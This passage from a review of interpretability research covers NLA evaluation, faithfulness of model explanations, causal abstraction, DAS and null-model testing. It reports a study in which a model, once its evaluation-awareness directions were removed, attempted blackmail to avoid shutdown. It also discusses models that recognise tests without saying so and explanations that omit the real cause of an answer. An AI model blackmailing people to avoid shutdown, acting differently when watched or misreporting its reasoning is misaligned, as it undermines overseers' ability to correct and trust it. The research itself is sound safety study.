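Šekrst and Geld object to how Anthropic measures the success of NLAs. Anthropic counts an explanation as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can meet this standard by identifying the activation without explaining what the activation does.

In one example, a description has two parts. The first links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second attributes it to a decision to soften bad news. The first part alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, someone could delete the second part, or replace it with a false account of the activation's purpose, without necessarily lowering the score.

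They contrast this with the Dallas experiment, where any answer other than "Sacramento" after the swap from Texas to California would have counted against the explanation. They want a similar test for at least a sample of an NLA's claims about what activations do.

Changing "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's answers, so one might object that the wording clearly matters. Šekrst and Geld anticipate this objection and accept that the edit led to a different activation, which affects the answer. But the steering showed this, not the reconstruction score. The activation might also represent the instructions in the prompt rather than a belief about what earns a reward.

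Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree about the score. They treat descriptions as hypotheses and support their case studies with steering, training data or other methods. The disagreement is sharper over evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test without saying so. Their NLA detected this more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld respond that the same pattern would appear if the model represented only that the prompts looked artificial.

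An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues provides somewhat stronger evidence, although it used the lens and a different model. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it remarked that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model made such remarks in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail 13 times. The representations therefore affect the model's behavior as well as how it describes the situation. It is still an open question whether they amount to a belief that someone is testing the model.

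### Whether an explanation uses the real cause

People can also ask a model why it gave an answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studies whether the cause of the answer has any influence on the explanation the model writes afterwards. The model might instead generate a plausible reason from the answer alone.

One experiment added a sentence to each multiple-choice question, claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, the model's explanation of its answer mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The claim could still have influenced the explanations that didn't mention it.

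Eftekharizadeh therefore looks inside the models, and pairs each common kind of evidence with a control:

| Evidence | Another possible reason | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for producing any text | Test other components of similar general importance |
| Activations copied from the answer run change the explanation | Any foreign activations would do so | Copy activations from a run with a different or neutral claim |
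| A direction predicts which option the expert chose, and changing it affects the explanation | Changing a similar direction would do so too | Find a direction in the same way, but with shuffled labels |

The relevant result is the difference between the real direction's effect and the control's. If the real direction shifts a score by 10 and the shuffled one shifts it by 7, only the difference of 3 is evidence that the expert's choice matters.

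In the strongest case from the three main models, a direction predicted the expert's choice well (R² = 0.95) and had a clearly larger effect than a random direction. But a direction derived from shuffled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. None of the three kinds of evidence passed its control in these models. A fourth model passed on one measure, although the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts.

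Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the causal link is "not established". The expert's claim could still affect the explanation in a way the experiments did not test.

The same standard is useful for the other methods in this section. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty", they compared the effect with that of a random vector. A stricter control would be another edit to the description that changes the activation by the same amount but is unrelated to the reward. The swap from "spider" to "ant" is a more specific test, because it succeeds only if the model gives an ant's number of legs. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce that answer so often.

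### Plausible and faithful descriptions

Šekrst and Geld use Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. NLA descriptions tend to sound plausible because training keeps them close to fluent English, so their fluency isn't evidence that they are faithful.

Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. Šekrst and Geld propose judging a description by how many of its predictions come true when researchers intervene on the model. They would report the part of a description that identifies an activation separately from the part that explains its role, and label the explanation a hypothesis until it passes such a test. They also want a stricter standard where a mistake would have serious consequences, as in a safety audit.

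One demanding prediction is that if a model has already planned its rhyme, changing the plan should also affect the words that lead up to it. Gurnee and colleagues found this in Sonnet 4.5, which completed one couplet with "the coming fight". When they replaced the planned "fight" with "light" at every position in the text, the ending became "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

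A successful intervention supports only the claim it tests. For example, the NLA's description of the carrot poem correctly suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", but it also referred to earlier lines that did not exist.

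## Testing whether a network carries out a stated algorithm

A description of a single activation gives researchers a few predictions to check. An algorithm gives them far more, because it fixes the output for every input and for every change to its intermediate steps. Geiger and colleagues turned this into a method in their 2021 paper on causal abstraction. It has three steps:

1. **State an algorithm.** Researchers write it as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. To add three numbers, for instance, an algorithm could compute S = x + y and then output S + z.
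2. **Propose an alignment map.** The map assigns each variable to a part of the network's activations. S might correspond to location L, a group of neurons in a middle layer.
3. **Test the map with interchange interventions.** Researchers choose two inputs, a base and a source. They run the algorithm on the base but give S the value it has for the source. They do the same in the network with the activations at L, and compare the two outputs.

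An interchange intervention performs the same operation on the network as activation patching. The method also uses the algorithm to determine the exact output to expect after each swap.

If b is the base and s is the source, the test is whether

A(b, with S from s) = N(b, with L from s)

where A is the algorithm's output and N is the network's. If this holds for every b and s, and the corresponding equality holds for the other variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this map.

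Real networks rarely achieve a perfect match, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (number of swaps after which the two outputs match) / (number of swaps tested)

### Why one swap proves little

In Geiger and colleagues' example, the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The normal output for the base is 6. In the source, x + y is 9, so after the swap the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, this seems to confirm that L holds x + y.

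But suppose the network instead stores y + z at L and adds x afterwards. In the source, y + z is 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) separates the two algorithms:

| What the network uses L for | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

The last row describes a unit that the network ignores, like h₁ in Geiger and colleagues' hand-built example.

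The algorithms that store x + y and y + z give the same answer only when x and z change by the same amount from base to source. With digits from 0 to 9, this happens in 6.7% of all possible base-source pairs. A network that stored y + z would therefore have an IIA of 6.7% for the x + y algorithm, and a modest random sample of swaps would be enough to reject that algorithm.

Some swaps can't show whether the network uses L. With (0, 3, 8) as the source, x + y is 3, the same as in the base, so the algorithm's output stays at 6. A network that ignores L would also still output 6. A good test needs many swaps that should change the output.

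Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network has already added x and y at L. L might hold them as two separate numbers that the network adds in a later layer. Every swap would still give the predicted output, because the output depends only on their sum. The test does show that L supplies all the information about x + y that the rest of the network uses.

### A test on language inference

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The sentences come from a template, and a known algorithm labels each pair correctly. It compares the matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into relations between phrases, and then works out the relation between the whole sentences.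 One of its intermediate variables is the relation between the objects of the two sentences. If the objects are "happy baker" and "baker", the relation is entailment, because every happy baker is a baker.

One of the two trained networks, a version of BERT, got 88.5% of the test examples right. The other, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions), got only 46.3% right, although it had reached 99.4% on its training examples.

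To find out whether BERT succeeded by computing the same intermediate relations as the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues tested one variable at a time. For each variable and each candidate location in the network, they:

1. took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly;
2. swapped the activations between every ordered pair of examples, a million swaps in total;
3. looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the output the algorithm predicted, and at least one swap changed the label.

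For almost every variable, the algorithm matched BERT on a substantial group of examples, while the groups for the BiLSTM were much smaller. The BiLSTM's low test accuracy cannot directly explain this difference, because the swaps used only examples it had answered correctly.

Using probes, the researchers could decode the relation between the objects at nearly every location that they tried in BERT, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few of these locations.

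There are two reasons for caution about the BERT result. First, the search selects the examples on which the algorithm fits after the researchers have seen the outcome of the swaps, so it does not predict whether the algorithm will fit a new pair of sentences. Second, BERT's training data included pairs of phrases labelled with their relation, as well as whole sentences, so training directly rewarded it for working out the intermediate relations. Without the phrase pairs, its test accuracy was only 54.5%, and a network trained only on whole sentences might not compute those relations.

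### Learning the alignment map

The 2021 study tried candidate locations one by one, which becomes impractical in large networks. It also assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons, while a network may represent a variable as a direction that involves many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to deal with both problems. DAS rotates the activation space and swaps coordinates in the rotated space.

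Example:

Suppose a network takes two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and decides whether both are true. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1). The obvious algorithm stores each input as a variable and checks whether both are true.

A researcher might guess that h₁ holds the first input. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the swap should turn the first input into 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, the swap changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false", so the algorithm fails under this map.

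However, the network has only rotated its inputs by 20°. Rotating the hidden units back gives

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

If the researcher swaps y₁ instead of h₁, the rotated values become (1, 1). In the original coordinates, these are h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted. The stated algorithm was correct, but the researcher had first matched its variable to h₁ instead of y₁.

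In a real network, nobody knows the angle beforehand. DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation R and improves it:

1. Multiply the base and source activations by R.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust R to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's prediction, and repeat with other pairs.

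The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on small networks they had trained to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 1.00 for this algorithm, while the best map found by searching over groups of neurons reached 0.60. An alternative algorithm that stores the identity of the first object never scored above 0.55, close to the 0.50 expected by chance.

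These scores are the best of three attempts and were measured on the same swaps that DAS used to learn the rotation, so the rotation might work only by accident. As a check, the researchers ran DAS on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. In small random networks, DAS did no better than chance. But when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, the IIA rose, because a large enough network contains so many random directions that some can be made to produce the right outputs.

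### Checking whether the network has combined the inputs

A location that supplies x + y might hold x and y separately. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by learning a second rotation inside the subspace that DAS had found. In the networks that compare objects, they tried to extract the identity of the first object from the coordinates for "the first pair matches". The IIA was about 0.51, so these coordinates seem to hold the result of the comparison but not the objects.

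Geiger and colleagues got the opposite result for a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The answer depends on whether the first word entails the second, and a negation reverses it. DAS found a perfect match, with one set of coordinates for the negation and another for the relation between the words. But the second rotation recovered the identity of a word from the coordinates for the relation, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They conclude that BERT uses those coordinates to store the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.

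An IIA of 1.00 therefore meant different things in the two networks. A researcher who had stopped at the first rotation would have concluded that both computed a relation at that point.

### An algorithm in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied an extended version of DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion weights. Their version also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. They prompted the model to answer "yes" only if an amount lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

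They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The two limits, stored as one interval | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

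An IIA of 0.86 is high here, because a swap rarely makes a model more accurate than it is without one. The first algorithm is a less detailed version of the second, so the two are compatible. The last two are real alternatives, and they scored only slightly higher than they did with a random rotation.

Comparing an algorithm with others is useful because any score looks better in isolation. Someone who tested only the midpoint algorithm might have reported that it predicts 70% of swaps without noticing that a random rotation gives about 60%.

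The rotation for Alpaca has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so it could easily have fitted quirks of the training prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore tested rotations on prompts that differed from those used to find them:

- They learned a rotation with the limits $5.49 and $8.49 and then changed the limits to $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 before the change and 0.95 after it.
- They added irrelevant text before the instruction, and the IIA was 0.83.
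- They asked for "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No", and the IIA was again 0.83. The match became worse only near the end of the computation, where the model has to choose the words of its answer.

They also ran the search on a model of the same size with random weights. It found rotations with an IIA of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. It also found directions that made the random model choose between "dog" and "give". But the IIA of these rotations fell to 0% on the prompts with changed limits, extra text or different answer words. Alpaca's rotation did not fail this way, which is better evidence for the result than its original score, because a rotation that only exploited random structure should have failed too.

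On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the best IIA was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism in these cases and narrowly misses the right answer.

### What the general theory adds

The addition example has three inputs and an obvious place to look for each variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general conditions under which a network carries out an algorithm.

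Their basic condition compares two routes. A researcher can intervene on the network and then translate its resulting state into the algorithm's variables. Or the researcher can translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same result:

τ(state of N after i) = state of A after ω(i)

Here i is an intervention on the network, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. In the addition example, i replaces the activations at L, and ω(i) replaces S.

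An algorithm is much simpler than a network, so τ has to discard detail. Geiger and colleagues show that it can do so through three operations:

- **Ignoring variables.** The map leaves out neurons that do not correspond to any part of the algorithm.
- **Merging variables.** All the neurons at L become the single variable S.
- **Merging values.** All the activation patterns at L that stand for a sum of 9 count as the same value.

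The choice of values can make an explanation better or worse. Geiger and colleagues mention a well-known philosophical example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that crimson makes it peck, because it would have pecked at scarlet too. "Red" is a better value because it lets us predict the bird's response to both colors.

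The theory also covers rotations of the activation space. Earlier versions required each variable to have its own neurons, so they could not describe variables that share neurons. Geiger and colleagues treat a rotated activation space as the same network in different coordinates, because reversing the rotation recovers everything. They can then apply the usual definition to the new coordinates.

Under these definitions, many other methods can be described as tests of very simple algorithms. A behavioural test corresponds to an algorithm with only an input and an output. Causal mediation analysis adds one variable between them, the mediator. A fuller algorithm would also specify which values the variable takes and how the output depends on them.

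Chan and colleagues proposed a related method, causal scrubbing, in 2022. Geiger and colleagues group it with ablation methods. It tests a hypothesis by swapping activations in ways that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is right. If L holds x + y, for example, replacing its activation for (1, 2, 3) with its activation for (3, 0, 8) should leave the output at 6, because x + y is 3 for both inputs. If L held y + z instead, the output would change to 1 + 8 = 9. Causal scrubbing also replaces the activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, so it can reveal that the hypothesis has left something out. Interchange interventions are better suited to checking whether a variable changes the output in the way an algorithm predicts.

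### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap along a learned direction can produce the predicted output even if the network does not normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

The output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

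In normal use, only h₃ carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call h₂ dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

Example:

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should.

Now suppose a researcher swaps along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source. Their components along this direction are 0.71 and 3.54. The swap multiplies the direction by the difference, 2.83, and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the base's hidden units, which become (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

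The output again matches the prediction exactly, even though the direction does not include h₃. The difference between the two inputs comes from h₁, and the swap uses this difference to switch on h₂.

A transformer's MLP has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the output.

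Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in GPT-2 small's circuit for the IOI task. An MLP that contributed little in the original study lies between the S-inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the name mover heads, which receive it. They used DAS to find a direction for the position signal in this MLP and another in the residual stream. They then swapped the activation along each direction between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, which should make the model choose the wrong name.

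| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Swapping only the direction in the MLP had a considerable effect, but swapping the whole MLP did not, and most of the direction's effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. They consider that direction a faithful representation, so they do not reject the method altogether.

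Makelov and colleagues' result may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not found them. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction has roughly the same effect as a small weight change like those ROME makes. Such an edit could activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### The reply to the dormant pathway objection

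In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They test h₃, which Makelov and colleagues accept as the correct direction, by removing its disconnected part. h₃ also has such a part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing it shrinks the vector (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the correct direction would be an illusion too.

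The 1.8 comes from using the shrunken vector without rescaling it, however. That vector has a length of about 0.45, while the formula for swapping along a direction assumes a length of 1. Rescaling it gives an output of exactly 5, so the correct direction passes, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The halfway direction from the example also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that points the same way. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network and supports neither side.

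Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because its hidden units can be rotated so that the halfway direction plays the part of h₃. The disagreement is about large models. Wu and colleagues argue that real inputs make activations vary in many directions, and that a genuine representation can overlap with directions that later layers ignore. They would treat the direction in the MLP as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of view by arguing that almost every MLP between two communicating components should contain such a direction. They find it implausible that all of these are representations whose effects normally cancel out.

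The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. The direction in the MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any structure. They usually saw values around 85% in their Alpaca experiments. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often share a task. A component that moves the logit difference halfway may never change the answer by itself, but three such components together would.

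Both arguments are reasonable, and reporting both measures would avoid most of the confusion. Here, the low IIA would have given a researcher impressed by the 46.7% reason for caution. Swapping the whole MLP is another easy check. If that has no effect but swapping one direction inside the MLP does, the researcher needs further evidence that the network normally uses that direction.

### Alignment maps without restrictions

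DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows an alignment map to be any reversible function of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without further limits on the map, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these are that different inputs always produce different activations in the layer, and that each possible output has some activation in the layer that can produce it.

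Under these assumptions, a very flexible map can act as a lookup table. In the addition example, the map could identify from the activations that the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), look up the answer 12, and produce an activation that makes the network output 12. The swap would succeed even though the map had done the addition instead of the network.

Sutter and colleagues also found the effect in practice:

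- In the task with two pairs of objects, simple maps fit the first layer better than later ones. With more powerful maps, this difference between layers disappeared.
- In randomly initialised networks, non-linear maps reached an IIA of more than 80%.
- In randomly initialised language models of the Pythia family, they reached 100% on the IOI task, although these models had learned nothing.
- They could also align the task with the smallest trained Pythia models, which are unable to do it.

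Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not apply if only linear maps, such as rotations, are allowed. But this restriction assumes that networks represent variables linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always do so. Researchers could therefore miss a variable that the network uses if they allow only rotations, or find variables that do not exist if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

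Even a map restricted to rotations can mislead, as the results for very wide random networks show. The checks from the Alpaca study are more convincing than such a restriction alone because they test the map directly. There is no reason to expect a map that has learned a lookup table for one set of prompts to work on prompts with new limits or different answer words. However, the study applied these checks to rotations, so it doesn't show how well they would expose a powerful non-linear map.

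Comparisons with untrained networks can also help. Sutter and colleagues found that as Pythia models learn, a simpler map is enough for perfect IIA on the IOI task. IIA alone doesn't show this change, since it can be 100% both before and after training. Researchers could therefore report how flexible the map must be for a trained network and for a random one, just as Hewitt and Liang compare a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.

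### What a match establishes

In this line of work, an explanation is correct if the algorithm and the network respond in matching ways to matching interventions. Correctness always depends on the alignment map and the set of inputs, so a claim should state both, along with the kinds of map the search allowed. The result for Alpaca covers amounts from $0.00 to $9.99 and limits between $2.50 and $7.50 apart. Within that range, there is a rotation under which swapping the results of the two comparisons gives the predicted answer up to 86% of the time. Wu and colleagues chose the range because Alpaca made too many errors outside it, and the algorithm may not describe what the model does there.

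A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because the algorithm may be wrong, the network may represent its variables in a way the map cannot express, or the search may have missed a good map. Researchers can test only the algorithms they think of.

Even if an algorithm scores perfectly, other algorithms may be equally correct. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes x − x + x. The network copies its input, and we can say equally well that the copy comes from the first x or the last.

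## Ruling out rival explanations

A network that computes x − x + x has more than one correct explanation because some of its computation is redundant. Trained networks also have redundant components. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that copy a name when the main name-copying heads are missing. Each interpretability method responds differently to redundancy, and we can see these differences in a network small enough to check by hand.

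### One network under every standard

Suppose a network has one input x, which is 0 or 1, and two hidden units that both copy it:

h₁ = x

h₂ = x

output = max(h₁, h₂)

The output always equals x. A researcher who wants to know which unit carries the signal gets a different impression from each method:

| Method | Test | Result | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Read x from one unit | Works perfectly for either unit | Both units represent x |
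| Indirect effect | Keep x at 0 and set one unit to 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 | Each unit carries the whole effect |
| Ablation | Keep x at 1 and set one unit to 0 | Output stays at 1 | Neither unit matters |
| Circuit search | Keep one unit and set the other to 0 | Output still equals x | Either unit is the whole circuit |
| Interchange intervention | Swap h₁ alone between two runs | 3 of 4 outputs match | h₁ is most of the mechanism |
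| Interchange intervention | Swap both units | 4 of 4 outputs match | The pair carries x |
| Reading the weights | Follow the connections | Two identical copies | Either copy is enough |

Changing x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, so the total effect is 1. The effect here is a difference because a ratio would mean dividing by zero. The indirect effect through each unit is also 1, so the two add up to twice the total effect.

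The circuit search finds two minimal circuits of one unit each, and both are perfectly faithful. Only the circuit with both units passes the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on the IOI circuit. The one-unit circuits fail because removing the unit breaks the circuit but not the full network, which still has a spare copy.

The interchange interventions test an algorithm that stores x in a single variable and outputs it. If the variable corresponds to h₁ alone, the swap fails when the base is 1 and the source is 0. The algorithm then outputs 0, but the model still outputs 1 because h₂ still holds 1. The resulting accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for a unit that has no effect, because half of the swaps should change nothing.

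A more detailed algorithm also passes every test. It copies x into two variables, one for each unit, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The two algorithms are compatible because the simpler one describes the same network in less detail.

Here, looking at the weights immediately shows which explanation is right. But in a large network, two copies of a mechanism could each involve thousands of weights, and nobody would notice them at a glance.

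### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. If someone can measure only the sum of two numbers, the individual numbers are not identifiable, however often they repeat the measurement.

In interpretability, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard. Faithfulness does not identify a single circuit in the network with two copies, because three circuits (h₁ alone, h₂ alone, and both together) reproduce the output perfectly. Running the network more often would not rule any of them out, but a new kind of test can. If x is 0 and the researcher sets h₁ to 1, the network outputs 1 but the circuit that contains only h₂ predicts 0, which rules out that circuit.

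*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, analyses this same network. It also proves that if some explanation answers every question about a network correctly, adding questions can shrink the set of explanations that do so but never enlarge it.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit a trained network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

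They first started from the network:

1. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own, without the other neurons and connections. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly.
2. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They then started from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and tried to match each intermediate gate to a group of neurons. They found 159 alignment maps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

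Example:

A single neuron can have several readings, depending on which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for the inputs (0, 0), 0.5 for (0, 1), 0.6 for (1, 0) and 1.4 for (1, 1). If activations above 0.3 count as 1, the neuron is an OR gate, but if only those above 1.0 do, it is an AND gate. Each choice also affects the possible readings of later neurons, so the number of readings multiplies.

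The 45,543 readings are weaker evidence of a problem than the 159 maps, because the readings only had to fit the activations that occur in normal use, while the maps also had to predict the result of every swap.

Some rival explanations barely differ. In another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a fixed depth, and four had perfect maps. Two of these can use the same two neurons. In one formula, they stand for "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1", while in the other they stand for "neither is 1" and "both are 1". This is the same computation with the meanings of 0 and 1 exchanged for those neurons. Other maps assign the same step to different neurons, so they really do differ on where the network computes that step.

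The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for readings of circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for alignment maps. The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one map, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

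These are toy networks, and large language models may behave differently. Méloux and colleagues respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small also has close rivals, since Shi and colleagues could remove some of its edges without making it much less faithful.

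### Dead salmons and null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% risk of a false alarm at each point, 1,000 points would produce about 50 false alarms by chance.

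In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a "dead salmon" is an explanation that a method finds in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Sparse autoencoders and unrestricted alignment maps have both produced such explanations for random networks.

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

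L(e) = average over all questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For an interchange intervention, each question is a swap, and D is 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they do not. Interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 1 − L(e).

Like any estimate, an explanation should come with a measure of uncertainty, such as how much it changes with another sample of prompts. If several explanations have the same error, researchers should report all of them. They should also compare their result with the result from a null model, which resembles the network but lacks the claimed mechanism. One null model has the same architecture but random weights. Others randomize only some layers, or shuffle the labels.

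To test a result, researchers apply the same method to B null models and calculate

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If 2 out of 100 random networks match the real network's score, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 null models each:

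- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of BERT were much better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. But no layer was significantly better than the same layer in random networks, although the later layers came closer.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than random networks.
- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. When random layers processed these embeddings, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

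A probe may detect sentiment even in a random network, because a review that contains the word "wonderful" is probably positive and the network may preserve enough information about its words. This doesn't mean that BERT ignores sentiment. Comparing the trained network with a random one separates what the trained layers add from what the input already contains. For geography, the trained layers add something, but much of the information is already in the embeddings.

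Null models help rule out explanations that would fit almost any network, but they can't distinguish between two explanations that fit equally well. In the network with two copies of x, for example, the circuits h₁ and h₂ would get the same result. To choose between good rivals, researchers need an intervention for which the explanations predict different outputs.

### Whether there is one true algorithm

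A realist would object that a network runs one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a view of this kind. They argue that a trained network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the representations it has learned and the computations it performs on them. If they are right, the tests on the XOR network were too weak to rule out the thousands of wrong readings.

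The network with two copies partly supports the realist view. Its weights show exactly how it works, and each single-unit circuit describes only part of that.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, without rejecting realism, that identifiability matters to realists too, because a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. This seems right, but it leaves open whether such evidence always exists. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two algorithms matched a network under every possible intervention, no experiment could distinguish between them.

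### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

When the evidence fits several explanations, a claim that one of them is correct depends on further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers rarely state these assumptions.

For example, the circuit that contains only h₁ reproduces the output perfectly. This score validates the circuit, but "h₁ is the mechanism" follows only if no other part can do the same job. Lin and Liu list typical assumptions for each method:

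- Activation patching assumes that the patch does not open a pathway the model normally leaves unused.
- Work with sparse autoencoders assumes that the dictionary contains the model's real features.
- Causal abstraction assumes that the search for an alignment map finds a genuine correspondence and not an accident of optimisation.
- Probing with ablation assumes that the ablation removes everything the model represents about the concept.

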